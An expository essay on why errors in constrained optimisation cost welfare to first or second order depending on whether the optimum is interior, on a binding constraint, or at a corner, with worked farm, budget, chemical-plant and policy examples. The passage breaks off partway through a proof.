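# First-order welfare losses when the optimum sits on a constraint boundary

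## Why small errors are cheap inside the feasible set and may not be at its edge

Constrained optimisation means finding the best choice when only some choices are available. Economists use it to model how a household divides its income among goods, and engineers use it to schedule power stations. The specification of a problem consists of a function that scores the choices and a list of constraints that rule some of them out. Some part of it is usually slightly wrong. A planner may overrate one public service relative to another or overestimate the budget. Even if she chooses the right plan, her contractors may carry it out imperfectly.

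The welfare loss from a planner's mistake depends on the mistake's size and, above all, on how fast the loss shrinks as the mistake shrinks. If the loss is proportional to the square of the mistake, a mistake ten times smaller causes a hundredth of the loss, and a reasonably careful planner can stop worrying. If the loss is proportional to the mistake itself, the same improvement reduces it only tenfold. A common argument, correct for some errors but not for others, places problems in the first group when the best choice lies well inside the constraints and in the second when it lies on their boundary. School calculus is enough to show where this argument goes wrong.

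### Welfare, constraints and shadow prices

Osborne's online tutorial, *Mathematical methods for economic theory*, describes a decision-maker's general problem as choosing the action a with the highest payoff u(a) from a set S of available actions. S is the feasible set, which contains all the choices that the constraints allow. In Osborne's examples, a consumer's feasible set is the affordable bundles of goods, and a firm's is the technically possible combinations of inputs and outputs. The payoff function is a welfare function when it measures what really matters, such as one household's wellbeing or the good of a whole population. Osborne notes that a firm may maximise its sales rather than its profit, and that a government may choose policies to maximise its chance of re-election, so the function that somebody maximises need not be the welfare function.

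The gradient of a function is its slope. With one choice variable it is the ordinary derivative, and with several it is a list of derivatives, one for each variable. A small move changes welfare by roughly the sum of each derivative times the distance moved in that variable. If the gradient is (1, 1), a move of (0.1, 0.1) raises welfare by roughly 0.2, whereas a move of (0.1, −0.1) leaves it roughly unchanged. So a function can have a non-zero gradient at a point and still be level in some directions from it.

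At an interior optimum, no constraint binds, so a small step in any direction is feasible. The gradient there must be zero, since otherwise a small step uphill would lead to a better choice. At a boundary optimum, at least one constraint binds and the gradient is not zero, so a step uphill would be an improvement but would violate a constraint. It is often hard to tell in advance which constraints bind. Osborne points out that for a consumer short of both money and time, simple properties of her utility function are not enough to determine whether she will run out of money, time, or both.

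*Optimization with inequality constraints*, a page of teaching notes, calls any constraint that holds with equality at the solution "binding". For questions about loss, it is more useful to call a constraint binding only if relaxing it would also raise the attainable welfare. The welfare gained per unit of relaxation is the constraint's multiplier, which economists also call its shadow price.

In symbols, let W be the welfare function, let the constraint be g(x) ≤ c, and let x* be the optimum. Subject to some regularity conditions, there is a multiplier λ such that

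∇W(x*) = λ∇g(x*), λ ≥ 0, and λ[g(x*) − c] = 0,

where ∇ stands for the gradient. These are the Kuhn–Tucker conditions, after Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, who presented their results in 1950; Osborne notes that William Karush had established such results in 1939. The equation for the gradient means that, at a boundary optimum with a single binding constraint, welfare rises most steeply straight out of the feasible set, at a right angle to its edge. The product condition gives a slack constraint a price of zero. However, as Osborne remarks, nothing in the conditions excludes a multiplier of zero on a constraint that does hold with equality. Such a constraint touches the optimum without holding it back, and it does not bind in the strict sense.

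*Optimization with an equality constraint* gives the example of a firm that must by law use equal amounts of two inputs, x and y, although it would earn more with a little extra y. A government inspector offers to overlook a small excess ε of y over x in return for a bribe. The most the firm will pay is its gain in profit, which is approximately λε, where λ is the multiplier on the constraint. If each input costs 1 per unit and output is x^(1/4) · y^(1/2), then λ is 1/3 and the firm will pay at most about ε/3.

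Without the regularity conditions, a problem can have a solution but no multiplier. *Optimization with inequality constraints* contains an example: maximise x subject to y ≤ (1 − x)³ and y ≥ 0. The feasible set narrows to a cusp at the solution, x = 1 and y = 0. If the lower limit on y drops from 0 to −0.001, the attainable x rises from 1 to 1.1, and the gain in x per unit of relaxation grows without bound as the relaxation shrinks. Ordinary budgets and capacity limits have no such cusps, and their multipliers are finite.

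The loss from an error is true welfare at the true optimum minus true welfare at the choice made. For small errors, a first-order loss is proportional to the error, and a second-order loss is proportional to its square.

### Flat ground around an interior optimum

Take a smooth welfare function W of one variable, and a displacement d away from the optimum x*. Taylor's theorem gives

W(x* + d) = W(x*) + W′(x*)d + ½W″(x*)d² + a remainder that shrinks faster than d².

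At an interior optimum W′(x*) is zero, so the term in d disappears and the loss is −½W″(x*)d² plus the remainder. The second derivative cannot be positive at a maximum, and if it is strictly negative the loss is second-order. With several variables, a matrix of second derivatives replaces W″. Each term then contains a product of two displacements, so halving all the displacements still quarters the loss.

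Suppose welfare is u(x) = ax − x²/2, where x lies between 0 and 1. For example, x could be the share of a field that a farmer plants with some crop, with a as the value of the first plantings and the squared term as the falling returns from planting on worse soil. The slope is a − x. With a = 0.5, the slope is zero at x = 0.5, an interior optimum, and a displacement of d in either direction lowers welfare by exactly d²/2. A displacement of 0.1 therefore lowers welfare by 0.005, and one of 0.01 lowers it by 0.00005.

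So far the error has been in the choice, but the planner may instead have misspecified the welfare function. At an interior optimum, a small error of this kind usually also causes only a small loss. A farmer who works with a = 0.6 when the truth is 0.5 will plant 0.6 of the field, a displacement of 0.1, and again lose 0.005. More generally, if the welfare function W has curvature k = −W″ at its peak and the error adds ε to its slope, the choice moves by about ε/k and the loss is about ε²/(2k). Both kinds of loss are second-order, but on a flatter peak a given error in carrying out the right plan causes a smaller loss, while a given error in the slope causes a larger one because it moves the choice further.

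Economists know the same fact from another side, as the envelope theorem. The lecture notes *The Envelope Theorem* introduce it with a firm that produces q units and sells them at a market price p. If the price goes up by a small amount Δp, the firm earns an additional qΔp on what it already produces. But it will also change its output, so a full answer seems to require a second calculation. It does not. At the profit-maximising output the last unit costs what it brings in, the change in output adds nothing to first order, and profit rises at the rate q. For a general objective f(x, θ) with a parameter θ, let x̂(θ) be the best choice and v(θ) the highest attainable value. The chain rule gives

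v′(θ) = ∂f/∂θ + (∂f/∂x)(dx̂/dθ),

and the product on the right is zero because ∂f/∂x is zero at the optimum.

That vanishing product is also the first-order loss from responding to θ wrongly. Another example from the notes shows this numerically. A firm with capital θ and output x earns a profit of θ − (x − θ)², so its best output is θ and its highest profit is also θ. If capital rises from 1 to 1.1, a manager who adjusts output to 1.1 earns 1.1, while one who overlooks the change and keeps output at 1 earns 1.09. The new capital raises the first manager's profit by 0.1, and overlooking it reduces the second manager's profit by only 0.01, the square of 0.1.

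The derivation above assumes that the best choice moves smoothly with the parameter. Osborne proves the theorem assuming only that the relevant derivatives of the objective and of its highest value exist. In one of his examples, the best choice is |r|, the absolute value of the parameter r, which has a kink at r = 0. The theorem still holds at the kink, and the loss there is still the square of the error. When r is actually 0, the payoff is −x², so an optimiser that works with r = 0.1 chooses x = 0.1 and loses 0.01.

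Moderate errors can still cause large losses. In *The Third Meaning of "First Order"* (2005), a blogger recalls a lecture in which a professor called a quadratic loss function arbitrary. The blogger, then a student, defended it with the Taylor argument, and the professor replied that one cannot know how close is close enough. He was right that the theorem doesn't settle this. Suppose, for example, that the loss is d²/2 + 1000d⁴, where d is the displacement. At a displacement of 0.01, the quadratic term accounts for 0.00005 of a total loss of 0.00006. At 0.1, it accounts for only 0.005 of a total loss of 0.105.

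In many applied problems, though, the flat region is wide. *Flat Earth Economics* (Pannell, 2006) argues that even large deviations from the optimal decision often make little difference to the payoff, so producers frequently have a wide margin for error and can attend to considerations that the model leaves out. Agricultural economists seem to have regarded this as well known, but the author of *Thinking like an economist 24* (2006) remembers first meeting the point in his honours year, in an exchange of journal comments, after several economics courses that never mentioned it. The evidence for wide flat regions comes from payoffs in certain models, especially in farm planning. Taylor's theorem guarantees a flat region around a smooth interior optimum but does not establish its width.

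### The slope at the edge

If a rises to 1.5 in the farmer's problem, the slope, 1.5 − x, is positive all the way to the end of the field, so the best choice is to plant the whole field. At x = 1 the slope is still 0.5, which is also the multiplier. If the field were 0.1 larger, the farmer could raise welfare from 1 to 1.045, a gain of nearly 0.5 per unit of extra land.

An inward displacement of d now reduces welfare by 0.5d + d²/2. The linear term, which was absent at the interior optimum, accounts for almost all of the loss when d is small. Leaving a tenth of the field unplanted reduces welfare by 0.055, eleven times the loss from the same displacement at a = 0.5. Leaving a hundredth unplanted reduces it by 0.00505, which is 101 times the interior loss. The ratio keeps growing as the displacement shrinks.

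| a | Best x | Slope at the best x | Loss from an inward displacement of 0.1 | Loss from an inward displacement of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 1.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.006 | 0.00015 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.00505 |

The row for a = 1 is a borderline case that the Kuhn–Tucker conditions allow. The best choice is exactly at the limit, but the slope there is zero, so more land would not help the farmer. The multiplier is therefore zero, and the constraint does not strictly bind. The losses match those of the interior optimum, so an optimum at the edge of the feasible set does not necessarily carry a linear loss.

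With a = 1.01 the constraint does bind, but weakly. The loss is 0.01d + d²/2, and the linear term is larger only when the displacement d is below 0.02. At d = 0.1, most of the loss still comes from the quadratic term. "First-order" describes the loss as errors become very small, so if the multiplier is tiny, the errors people actually make may never be small enough for the linear term to dominate.

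### The common argument and its missing step

The case for expensive errors at the boundary runs as follows.

1. A constraint binds at the optimum.
2. The gradient of welfare is therefore not zero there.
3. A small displacement of the choice therefore costs a first-order amount of welfare.
4. A small error in the specification therefore costs a first-order amount of welfare.

If a constraint is binding, so that relaxing it would raise welfare, the gradient of a smooth concave welfare function cannot be zero at the best feasible choice. A concave function's slope never increases along any line, so a point with zero gradient is the function's highest point. If the best feasible choice were such a point, relaxing the constraint would gain nothing. The Kuhn–Tucker equation gives the same result, because it sets the welfare gradient equal to a positive multiplier times a non-zero constraint gradient.

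The claim about displacements holds only for moves against the gradient, along which welfare falls at a non-zero rate. For moves at a right angle to the gradient, the first-order change is zero. This second case doesn't arise in the farmer's problem because the choice is a single number, so every feasible displacement from x = 1 is inward, directly against the gradient.

A specification error may not move the choice off the boundary, though the final inference, from displacements to specification errors, assumes that it does. If the true a is 1.5 and the farmer works with 1.4, the slope she calculates is too low but still positive at x = 1, so she plants the whole field and loses nothing. A farmer who uses the correct a but whose map shows a field of 0.9 plants 0.9 and loses 0.055. Their losses differ even though each had one number in the specification wrong by 0.1 and both had a boundary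 optimum with the same multiplier.

So the argument needs to distinguish errors by what they are about. An objective error is a difference between the welfare function and the function that the optimiser maximises, such as the farmer's wrong a. These errors are often deliberate simplifications. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* starts from the observation that value is complex and hard to measure, so people improve test scores when they care about education, or step counts when they care about health. Test scores and step counts are proxies, which are objectives given to an optimiser in place of true welfare.

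A constraint error is a difference between the true feasible set and the one the optimiser works with, as with the map of the field. If the map had shown a field of 1.1 instead, the plan would have been impossible to carry out, which raises the question of what happens to an infeasible plan. An execution error is a difference between the intended choice and the one carried out. For example, the farmer decides to plant the whole field, but the seed runs out at 0.9. Here the displacement is the error itself, so relating the two requires no further assumption.

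When the error is in the objective, the welfare loss has a general upper bound, whether or not a constraint binds. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026), a paper on welfare economics in economies with advanced AI, considers a delegate that uses a proxy to choose on somebody's behalf, and finds that the size of the divergence between the proxy and the true objective controls the welfare loss. The proof does not need a concave welfare function. In one version of the proof, the proxy P differs from true welfare W by at most δ at every feasible choice, x* is the true optimum, and z is the feasible choice that maximises P. Then W(x*) ≤ P(x*) + δ ≤ P(z) + δ ≤ W(z) + 2δ. The first and last inequalities follow from the limit on the divergence, and the middle one holds because z maximises P. The loss W(x*) − W(z) is therefore at most 2δ.

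This ceiling guarantees that a proxy that is nearly right everywhere cannot do great harm, but it is a worst case and often far above the actual loss. A farmer who uses 0.6 when the true a is 0.5 has a proxy that is off by 0.1x, which is at most 0.1. Her ceiling is 0.2 and her loss is 0.005. If she uses 1.4 when the true a is 1.5, the ceiling is again 0.2 but the loss is zero. The order of the loss depends on where the error moves the choice, which cannot be determined from the ceiling.

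### A binding constraint is not yet a corner

The farmer who planted everything made an error too small to change her choice. In problems with more than one good, even an error that changes the choice can cause little welfare loss while a constraint binds.

Suppose we divide a budget of 1 between amounts x and y of two goods that each cost 1 per unit, so that x + y ≤ 1. Welfare is w ln x + (1 − w) ln y, where the weight w, between 0 and 1, measures the importance of the first good. More of either good always increases welfare, so the budget binds. The best division is x = w and y = 1 − w. At that point the gradient of welfare is (1, 1) for any w, and the multiplier on the budget is 1. By the common argument, small errors in this problem should reduce welfare about as much as they can at any boundary optimum.

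Suppose the true weight is 0.5 and the optimiser uses 0.55. It buys 0.55 of the first good and 0.45 of the second, and the loss is about 0.005. If it instead uses the correct weight but wastes 5% of the budget, it buys 0.475 of each good, and the loss is −ln 0.95, or about 0.051, ten times as much. Dividing both errors by ten raises the ratio to about a hundred: the loss is about 0.00005 when the weight is wrong by 0.005, and about 0.005 when 0.5% of the budget is wasted.

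The two errors have different effects because they move the choice in different directions. A wrong weight shifts spending from one good to the other but leaves total spending at 1, so the choice moves along the budget line. Each unit added to x takes one unit from y, and with a gradient of (1, 1) the gain and the loss cancel. Welfare is flat to first order along the line for the same reason that it is flat at an interior optimum: if it rose in either direction, the optimiser could have moved that way without spending more. Waste moves the choice off the line into the interior of the feasible set, so both goods fall and both reductions lower welfare to first order.

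In this example the loss from a wrong weight w′ has an exact formula,

w ln(w/w′) + (1 − w) ln[(1 − w)/(1 − w′)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For small errors it is approximately (w′ − w)²/[2w(1 − w)], so the loss is second-order. The same formula turns up in gambling. A bettor who puts her whole capital on two horses at even odds, and who wants it to grow as fast as possible in the long run, should stake on each horse a share equal to its chance of winning; a misjudged chance slows the growth of her capital by the divergence. Meister (2024), in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, uses the divergence in a related model, in which an asset price follows the flips of a biased coin, to trace how a misjudged bias and a miscalculated investment fraction affect the growth of a portfolio.

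How small an error must be for the approximation to be accurate depends on the weight. The approximation is excellent for an error of 0.05 when w = 0.5. But when the true weight is 0.05 and the working weight is 0.01, it gives a loss of about 0.017, while the exact loss is about 0.041. The professor's warning about closeness applies along a budget line as well as in the interior.

The budget problem has a boundary optimum but no corner. A corner here is a boundary optimum from which every feasible move lowers welfare at a non-zero rate. Textbooks use "corner solution" for the choice of a consumer who buys none of some good. A household that buys no tobacco and divides its income between food and housing is at a corner in the textbook sense but not in the sense used here, because it can trade a little food for a little housing with no first-order loss of welfare.

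One of Osborne's examples minimizes the squared distance to (4, 4) subject to x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 and x₁ + 3x₂ ≤ 9. The solution is (2, 2), where only the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 4 binds. A step of (0.1, −0.1) along that edge adds 0.02 to the squared distance, while a step of (−0.1, −0.1) into the interior adds 0.82. If the target moves to (3.5, 6.5) and the constraints stay the same, the solution becomes (1.5, 2.5), the corner where both constraints bind. The same step of (0.1, −0.1) along the first edge now adds 0.42, nearly all of it first-order, and a step of (−0.3, 0.1) along the other edge adds 0.5. Every feasible step away from this corner causes a first-order loss.

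At a corner, any displacement causes a first-order loss. But a corner also tends to hold the choice in place when the objective changes a little, as the end of the field kept the farmer's choice in place despite the wrong value of a. Dassiou's note on short-run and long-run cost curves gives an example from production theory. Textbooks draw the short-run total cost curve, for a fixed amount of some factor such as machinery, as tangent to the long-run curve. Dassiou points out that with corner solutions the tangency can fail, and the same amount of the fixed factor can remain the best choice over a range of output levels.

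The envelope theorem has a version for binding constraints, which brings these cases under one formula. Write the constraint as G(x, θ) ≤ 0. *The Envelope Theorem* proves that, where the best choice moves smoothly with θ,

v′(θ) = ∂f/∂θ − λ ∂G/∂θ.

The change in the choice again adds no term of its own. If θ enters only the objective, like the weight in the budget problem, then ∂G/∂θ is zero and the formula is the same as for an interior optimum, even though the gradient of welfare is not zero. If θ enters only the constraint, like the size of the budget, then ∂f/∂θ is zero and the formula reduces to the multiplier times the shift in the constraint.

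## Errors about the constraint and errors of execution

The common argument is right about errors in the constraint, and the envelope theorem gives their price. When the parameter is the limit b itself, in a constraint g(x) ≤ b, the formula in *The Envelope Theorem* reduces to

v′(b) = λ.

An optimiser that works with a limit of b − d when the true limit is b finds the best choice in a smaller set and attains v(b − d). It loses v(b) − v(b − d), which is λd to first order, so we can estimate the loss without knowing which choice it makes.

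The multiplier depends on b, so the loss from a larger error is the error times the average multiplier between the true limit and the mistaken one. When a = 1.5, the farmer's multiplier is 0.5 at the true field size of 1 and 0.6 at a size of 0.9. The average, 0.55, times the error of 0.1 gives the loss of 0.055 from the faulty map. Using only the multiplier at the true limit would give 0.05. In concave problems like this one, the multiplier never falls as the limit tightens, so λd never overstates the loss from a limit set too low.

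When a = 0.5, the farmer plants half the field whether the map correctly shows 1 or wrongly shows 0.9, so the error causes no loss. The map changes her plan only if it shows less than 0.5. Even a map showing 0.4, which is wrong by 0.6, causes a loss of only 0.005.

A limit can also be a minimum requirement. In another example from the notes, a firm produces a required quantity at the lowest possible cost, and the multiplier on the requirement is the firm's marginal cost. If the firm thinks a customer needs 102 units when he needs 100, and it can't sell the extra two, it wastes about twice its marginal cost. With several binding constraints, the total first-order loss is the sum of each error times its constraint's multiplier. If an extra hour of machine time is worth $200 to the firm and an extra tonne of storage is worth $5, an error of one hour costs as much as an error of 40 tonnes, so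 the firm should measure machine time more carefully.

Without a finite multiplier, the loss can be much more than proportional to the error. In the earlier problem with a cusp, an optimiser that uses the constraint y ≥ 0.001 instead of y ≥ 0 reaches x = 0.9 instead of 1. The loss is the cube root of the error, so making the error a thousand times smaller makes the loss only ten times smaller.

### Limits set too low and limits set too high

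Understating the limit loses some value but still gives a feasible plan. If the limit is overstated, the plan may be impossible to carry out, and the loss then depends on what happens instead.

A household divides a budget of 1 equally between two equally important goods, and the multiplier on the budget is 1. If the household believes it has 0.95, it loses 0.051 units of welfare, the same as if it had wasted 5% of the budget. If it believes it has 1.05, it plans to buy 0.525 of each good, which it cannot afford. The shop might cut both orders in the same proportion, or fill the order for the first good and sell the household as much of the second as it can still afford. The household might overdraw its account and incur a penalty of 3 units of welfare for each unit overspent. Or the shop might cancel the whole order, so that the household can get only half the optimal amounts elsewhere.

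| Belief about the budget, and what follows | Loss if the belief is wrong by 0.05 | Loss if it is wrong by 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 0.051 | 0.0050 |
| Too high, both orders cut in proportion | 0 | 0 |
| Too high, first good served first | 0.00125 | 0.0000125 |
| Too high, penalty of 3 per unit overspent | 0.101 | 0.0100 |
| Too high, order cancelled | 0.693 | 0.693 |

Rationing causes only a second-order loss here because the household still spends exactly 1, so its choice stays on the budget line, where welfare is flat to first order. With a penalty, the loss is again first-order. Its rate is the penalty minus the multiplier, because the household enjoys the extra goods. If the order is cancelled, the loss is the same however small the error was, so estimating the budget more carefully doesn't help unless it prevents the overspending entirely.

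Serving the goods in order causes a larger loss when there are many of them. With ten equally important goods and a budget overstated by 5%, the first nine receive their full planned amounts and the last absorbs the whole shortfall, for a loss of 0.016. With twenty goods, the last receives almost nothing and the loss is 0.103, about twice the loss from understating the budget by the same amount.

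A planner who is unsure of her budget should therefore err towards the mistake that does less harm. With the penalty of 3, she should raise her planned spending until 3 times the chance of overspending equals the multiplier of 1, which means accepting a one-in-three chance of an overdraft. If overspending meant a cancelled order, she would stay much further below her best guess of the budget.

Post-hoc regret, a measure used in training prediction models for optimisation, covers both kinds of mistake. Nguyen, Gust and Le (2026), in *PolyStepOR*, define it as how much worse the objective value of the corrected decision is than that of the true optimum, plus a penalty for making the correction. They credit the idea of correcting decisions afterwards to earlier work, including 2023 papers by Hu and colleagues. One of their examples is a knapsack problem in which the item values and the capacity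 are known but the weights have to be predicted.

Suppose a van can carry 10 units of weight and there are three parcels. Parcel A is worth 10 and weighs 6, B is worth 7 and weighs 5, and C is worth 4 and weighs 4. The best load is A and C, worth 14. If the model predicts a weight of 4 for B, the optimiser picks A and B, which turn out to weigh 11. The driver leaves B behind, delivers a load worth 10 and pays a penalty of, say, 1, so the post-hoc regret is 5. If the model instead predicts a weight of 5 for C, the optimiser rejects A and C together as too heavy and picks B and C. That load fits but is worth only 11, so the regret is 3.

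The loss depends on the repair rule as much as on the prediction. A driver who could swap B for C at the depot would still deliver the best load, so the penalty would be the only loss from the first mistake. Because parcels are indivisible, the loss also doesn't shrink smoothly with the error. Predicting 4.01 for C has the same effect as predicting 5.

### Noise and the distance from the limit

If execution errors are random and crossing the limit does serious harm, the planner has to aim some way inside it, and most of the welfare loss comes from this safety margin.

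Suppose the farmer's contractor plants a little more or less than she asks, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and a neighbour's land begins where her field ends. When a = 0.5, she asks for half the field, and her average loss from the noise is half its variance, or 0.0002. When a = 1.5, she would like to plant the whole field, but if she asked for that, the contractor would trespass half the time. She therefore lowers the target by two standard deviations, to 0.96. If the noise is normally distributed, he then trespasses about once in 44 plantings. Lowering the target causes a loss of 0.0208 and the noise adds 0.0002, for a total of 0.021, about a hundred times the loss at the interior optimum.

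A more careful contractor, with half the noise (a standard deviation of 0.01), would halve the loss at the boundary to 0.010 and quarter the loss at the interior optimum to 0.00005.

The best set-back grows slowly with the loss from a trespass, at least when the noise is normally distributed. If the farmer loses 0.2 from each trespass, the best set-back is two standard deviations. If the farmer loses ten times as much, it is about 2.9 standard deviations, and the loss from set-back and noise rises from 0.021 to 0.031. If extreme errors were more frequent than under a normal distribution, the set-back would have to grow faster.

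If a fence stopped the contractor at the edge of the field and hitting it did no harm, the farmer wouldn't need a set-back. She would lose about 0.004 by aiming exactly at the fence, because he would still fall short half the time. Asking for 1.04, just past the fence, would reduce the loss to about 0.0001.

*Self-optimizing control Theory* (Skogestad, 2025), a set of lecture slides on process control, illustrates the two kinds of optimum with runners. A sprinter over 100 metres should run at maximum power, which requires "no thinking". A marathon runner has an interior optimum, because too much or too little power lengthens her total time, and the best power changes with the slope of the road. Skogestad suggests that she keep her heart rate constant, which adjusts her power roughly correctly without any new calculation.

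In *Work on self-optimizing control*, Skogestad defines self-optimising control as acceptable operation under all conditions with constant setpoints, the values at which a controller tries to hold variables. The conditions include outside disturbances and implementation errors, and whether operation is acceptable depends on the size of the loss. Heart rate is an example of a self-optimising variable.

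Even at an interior optimum, controlling the wrong variable can cause a large loss. In one example from the slides, the cost is (u − d)², where u is the operator's setting and d is a disturbance of at most 1. The best setpoint for 0.1(u − d) is zero whatever the disturbance, but this variable responds so weakly to u that a measurement error of 1 shifts u by 10 and causes a loss of 100. Controlling 10u − 5d instead gives a worst-case loss of 0.26, although its best setpoint moves with the disturbance. The loss is second-order in both cases, but it is large for the first variable because a modest measurement error produces a large error in the setting.

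### Back-off in chemical plants

Process engineers call a constraint active when it holds with equality, and call the distance operators keep from it the back-off. According to *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control*, the economic optimum of a chemical plant generally lies where several constraints meet, and the best back-off depends on the plant's dynamics, the expected disturbances and the control system. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020) describe the simplest approach, which is to hold active constraints at their limits, possibly with a safety margin. Skogestad notes that any back-off from an active constraint causes a loss, and recommends controlling these constraints first.

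Better control is valuable because it allows a smaller back-off. Narraway and Perkins (1993), in *Selection of process control structure based on linear dynamic economics*, presented a systematic method for choosing, on economic grounds, which variables to measure and which to adjust. *Economic plant-wide control design with backoff estimations using internal model control* describes the later back-off approach as a search for the control structure whose required back-offs cost the least.

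*Self-Optimizing Steady-State Back-Off Approach for Control Structure Selection* (Bottari, Marchetti and Marchetti, 2019) uses a small linear model of a hypothetical plant, which is simple enough that we can check the multipliers exactly. The operator sets two inputs, u₁ and u₂, each between 0 and 1, to maximise a profit of 6.85u₁ + 2.95u₂. Three outputs must not exceed zero, and disturbances can shift each of them. Without disturbances, the maximum profit is 5.58, with the first two outputs at their limits. Solving the model's equations gives a multiplier of 1.95 on the first limit and 4.90 on the second.

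| Way of running the plant | Back-off from the first limit | Back-off from the second limit | Profit | Loss against 5.58 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs fixed | 0.270 | 0.300 | 3.584 | 2.00 |
| First and second outputs controlled | 0.427 | 0 | 4.750 | 0.83 |
| Second output and a weighted sum of the inputs controlled | 0.27 | 0 | 5.056 | 0.53 |

With both inputs fixed, the operator has to stay far enough from each limit that the worst disturbance doesn't breach it. The multipliers times the back-offs, 1.95 × 0.270 + 4.90 × 0.300, account for the whole loss of 2.00. Controllers that hold the first two outputs steady need a back-off only because disturbances sometimes bring a third output's limit into play. To stay within that limit, the first output has to be kept 0.427 below its own, which loses 1.95 × 0.427 = 0.83. The last scheme keeps the second output at its limit and holds a weighted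 sum of the inputs constant. Its back-off of 0.27 in the table is calculated from its profit and the multiplier.

Copying settings from the undisturbed optimum can greatly reduce profit. Another scheme that Bottari and colleagues consider controls the second output and fixes u₂. With u₂ at 0.61, the scheme needs no back-off from the second limit and profit is 4.470. With u₂ at 0.325, its best value in undisturbed conditions, the scheme needs a back-off of 0.57 from that limit, and the profit equation gives only about 1.67 without disturbances. Govatsmark and Skogestad address this problem by computing robust setpoints, which include the best back-off for a given set of disturbances and implementation errors.

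In a factory's accounts, the back-off appears as product giveaway, such as a slightly overfilled package. Guidance from the American Institute of Chemical Engineers is to value giveaway at the net selling price if the plant could sell the excess, and otherwise at production cost. The yearly total is the most that an investment in better control could return. According to the guidance, control specialists can narrow the variation, but other people are responsible for shifting the target. A plant that narrows the variation without moving the target gains almost nothing, because only a smaller back-off recovers the first-order part of the loss.

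### Safety margins for estimated limits

Often the planner has to estimate from data whether a plan satisfies the constraint. Dal Torrione, Park and Forastiere (2026), in *Constrained Stochastic Policy Targeting under Heterogeneous Partial Interference*, study a policymaker who wants to treat as few people as possible while keeping an average outcome, such as school attendance, above a target. Treating one person can affect others in the same household or village. Because sampling error can make a policy that misses the target appear to meet it, their method penalizes any policy unless its estimated outcome exceeds the target by a safety margin.

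They tested the method on simulated data, with 500 datasets at each of four sample sizes and ten people in each cluster. The target was 0.75, and the best policy that meets it treats 31.85% of people. To set the margin, the method fitted policies on four fifths of the clusters and checked how often those policies met the target on the remaining fifth. The table below shows the results for the simplest version, with its last two columns calculated from the others.

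| Clusters | Average margin | Share treated | Excess over the best policy | Excess per unit of margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.241 | 0.461 | 0.143 | 0.59 |
| 400 | 0.171 | 0.420 | 0.102 | 0.59 |
| 800 | 0.128 | 0.392 | 0.074 | 0.58 |
| 2,000 | 0.083 | 0.368 | 0.050 | 0.60 |

The excess is almost exactly proportional to the margin, at about 0.6 times its size, as we would expect if the multiplier were roughly constant. The resulting policies meet the target in at least 98% of the simulations. The policymaker can get similar protection with a smaller excess by adapting the margin to how precisely she can estimate each policy's outcome from the data. With 200 clusters, this halves the average margin to 0.121 and reduces the share treated from 46% to 41%, and more than 99% of the policies still meet the target.

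The margin protects against random error but not against a systematic mistake about the constraint. Dal Torrione and colleagues also ran a version that ignored the effects of treatment on other people. It overestimated the outcomes of policies that treat few people, and its margin shrank as the sample grew. With 200 clusters, 87% of its policies met the target, but with 2,000 only 14% did. Their average outcome of 0.729 was not far below the target, so these failures would matter much less than the percentages suggest to a policymaker who values falling slightly short almost as much as meeting the target.

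Their theory bounds the loss in terms of the number of clusters, N. Under mild conditions, the cost of a margin ε is at most proportional to ε. In their general bound, estimation error contributes a term proportional to 1/(ε√N), so a smaller margin makes the policy cheaper but less reliable. The best compromise is a margin proportional to N^(−1/4), and the bound then shrinks at the same rate. If some available policy exceeds the target by a fixed amount, a margin just larger than the likely estimation error is enough, and the bound improves to √(log N / N). They call this fixed amount slack, but the constraint can still bind, because the cheapest adequate policy usually only just meets the target.

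The loss falls faster with more data when the constraint really is slack at the optimum. Suppose the farmer measures her field repeatedly, each time with a standard deviation of 0.2, and plants the average measurement less two standard errors. With a = 1.5, the constraint binds, and she loses about 0.021 after 100 measurements and 0.0020 after 10,000. With a = 0.5, the constraint is slack, and her plan is far enough from the edge that errors in the field's size have practically no effect. If she has to estimate a instead, with the same precision, she loses 0.0002 after 100 measurements and 0.000002 after 10,000. In general, with smooth welfare and data available before the decision, the loss falls roughly as 1/√N when an estimated constraint binds and as 1/N when it does not.

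This gap can close when the optimiser has to learn while it acts. *The Value of Information in Resource-Constrained Pricing* (Ao, Jiang and Simchi-Levi, 2026) considers a firm that sells products from limited stocks over T periods and chooses only the prices. In the paper's experiments, when customers request more than the remaining stock allows, the firm scales all requests down by the same factor. An error in one period also shrinks the feasible set for every later period. The paper measures the firm's total loss against a benchmark in which demand always equals its expected value.

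If the firm knows how demand depends on price, the loss grows no faster than log T. A firm that never changed its initial prices would do worse, because total requests would typically differ from their expected value by an amount proportional to √T. When the stock limit binds, this deviation causes a first-order loss. In Ao and colleagues' method, the firm avoids this by correcting its sales targets for the accumulated error.

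If the firm has to learn the demand, the bound rises to √T, and no method can improve on that rate in general. The bound applies when each binding stock limit has a clearly positive multiplier and every other limit has room to spare. It also applies when no limit binds, and the rate is no better in that case because the losses from experimenting with prices are enough to produce it. A firm that moves its price by δ to learn about demand loses an amount proportional to δ² per period, or δ²T overall. Its remaining uncertainty about the best price costs it a total proportional to 1/δ². The sum of these losses is smallest when δ² is proportional to 1/√T, which makes both proportional to √T, even though each pricing error causes only a second-order loss.

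## Errors in the objective: when the loss is zero or quadratic

The examples of the farmer who underrates her crop and the household that misjudges the weights of two goods showed that the common argument can fail for errors in the objective. Two short proofs explain why. Both depend on how fast welfare falls as the choice moves away from the optimum within the feasible set.

### Two short proofs

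Suppose an optimiser knows the feasible set but maximises u + eh, where u is welfare, h is the shape of the error and e is its size. Suppose also that h changes by at most L per unit of distance, so that the slope of the whole error is at most eL. Let x* be the true optimum, z the choice that the optimiser makes, and d the distance between them. Since x* is also feasible and z maximises the proxy,

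u(z) + eh(z) ≥ u(x*) + eh(x*).

Rearranging gives

u(x*) − u(z) ≤ e[h(z) − h(x*)] ≤ eLd.

The loss is therefore at most eL for each unit of distance that the choice moves. To limit the distance we need a growth condition, which is a lower bound on how fast welfare falls as a feasible choice moves away from the optimum. Suppose welfare falls by at least cd² for some positive c. Then

cd² ≤ u(x*) − u(z) ≤ eLd,

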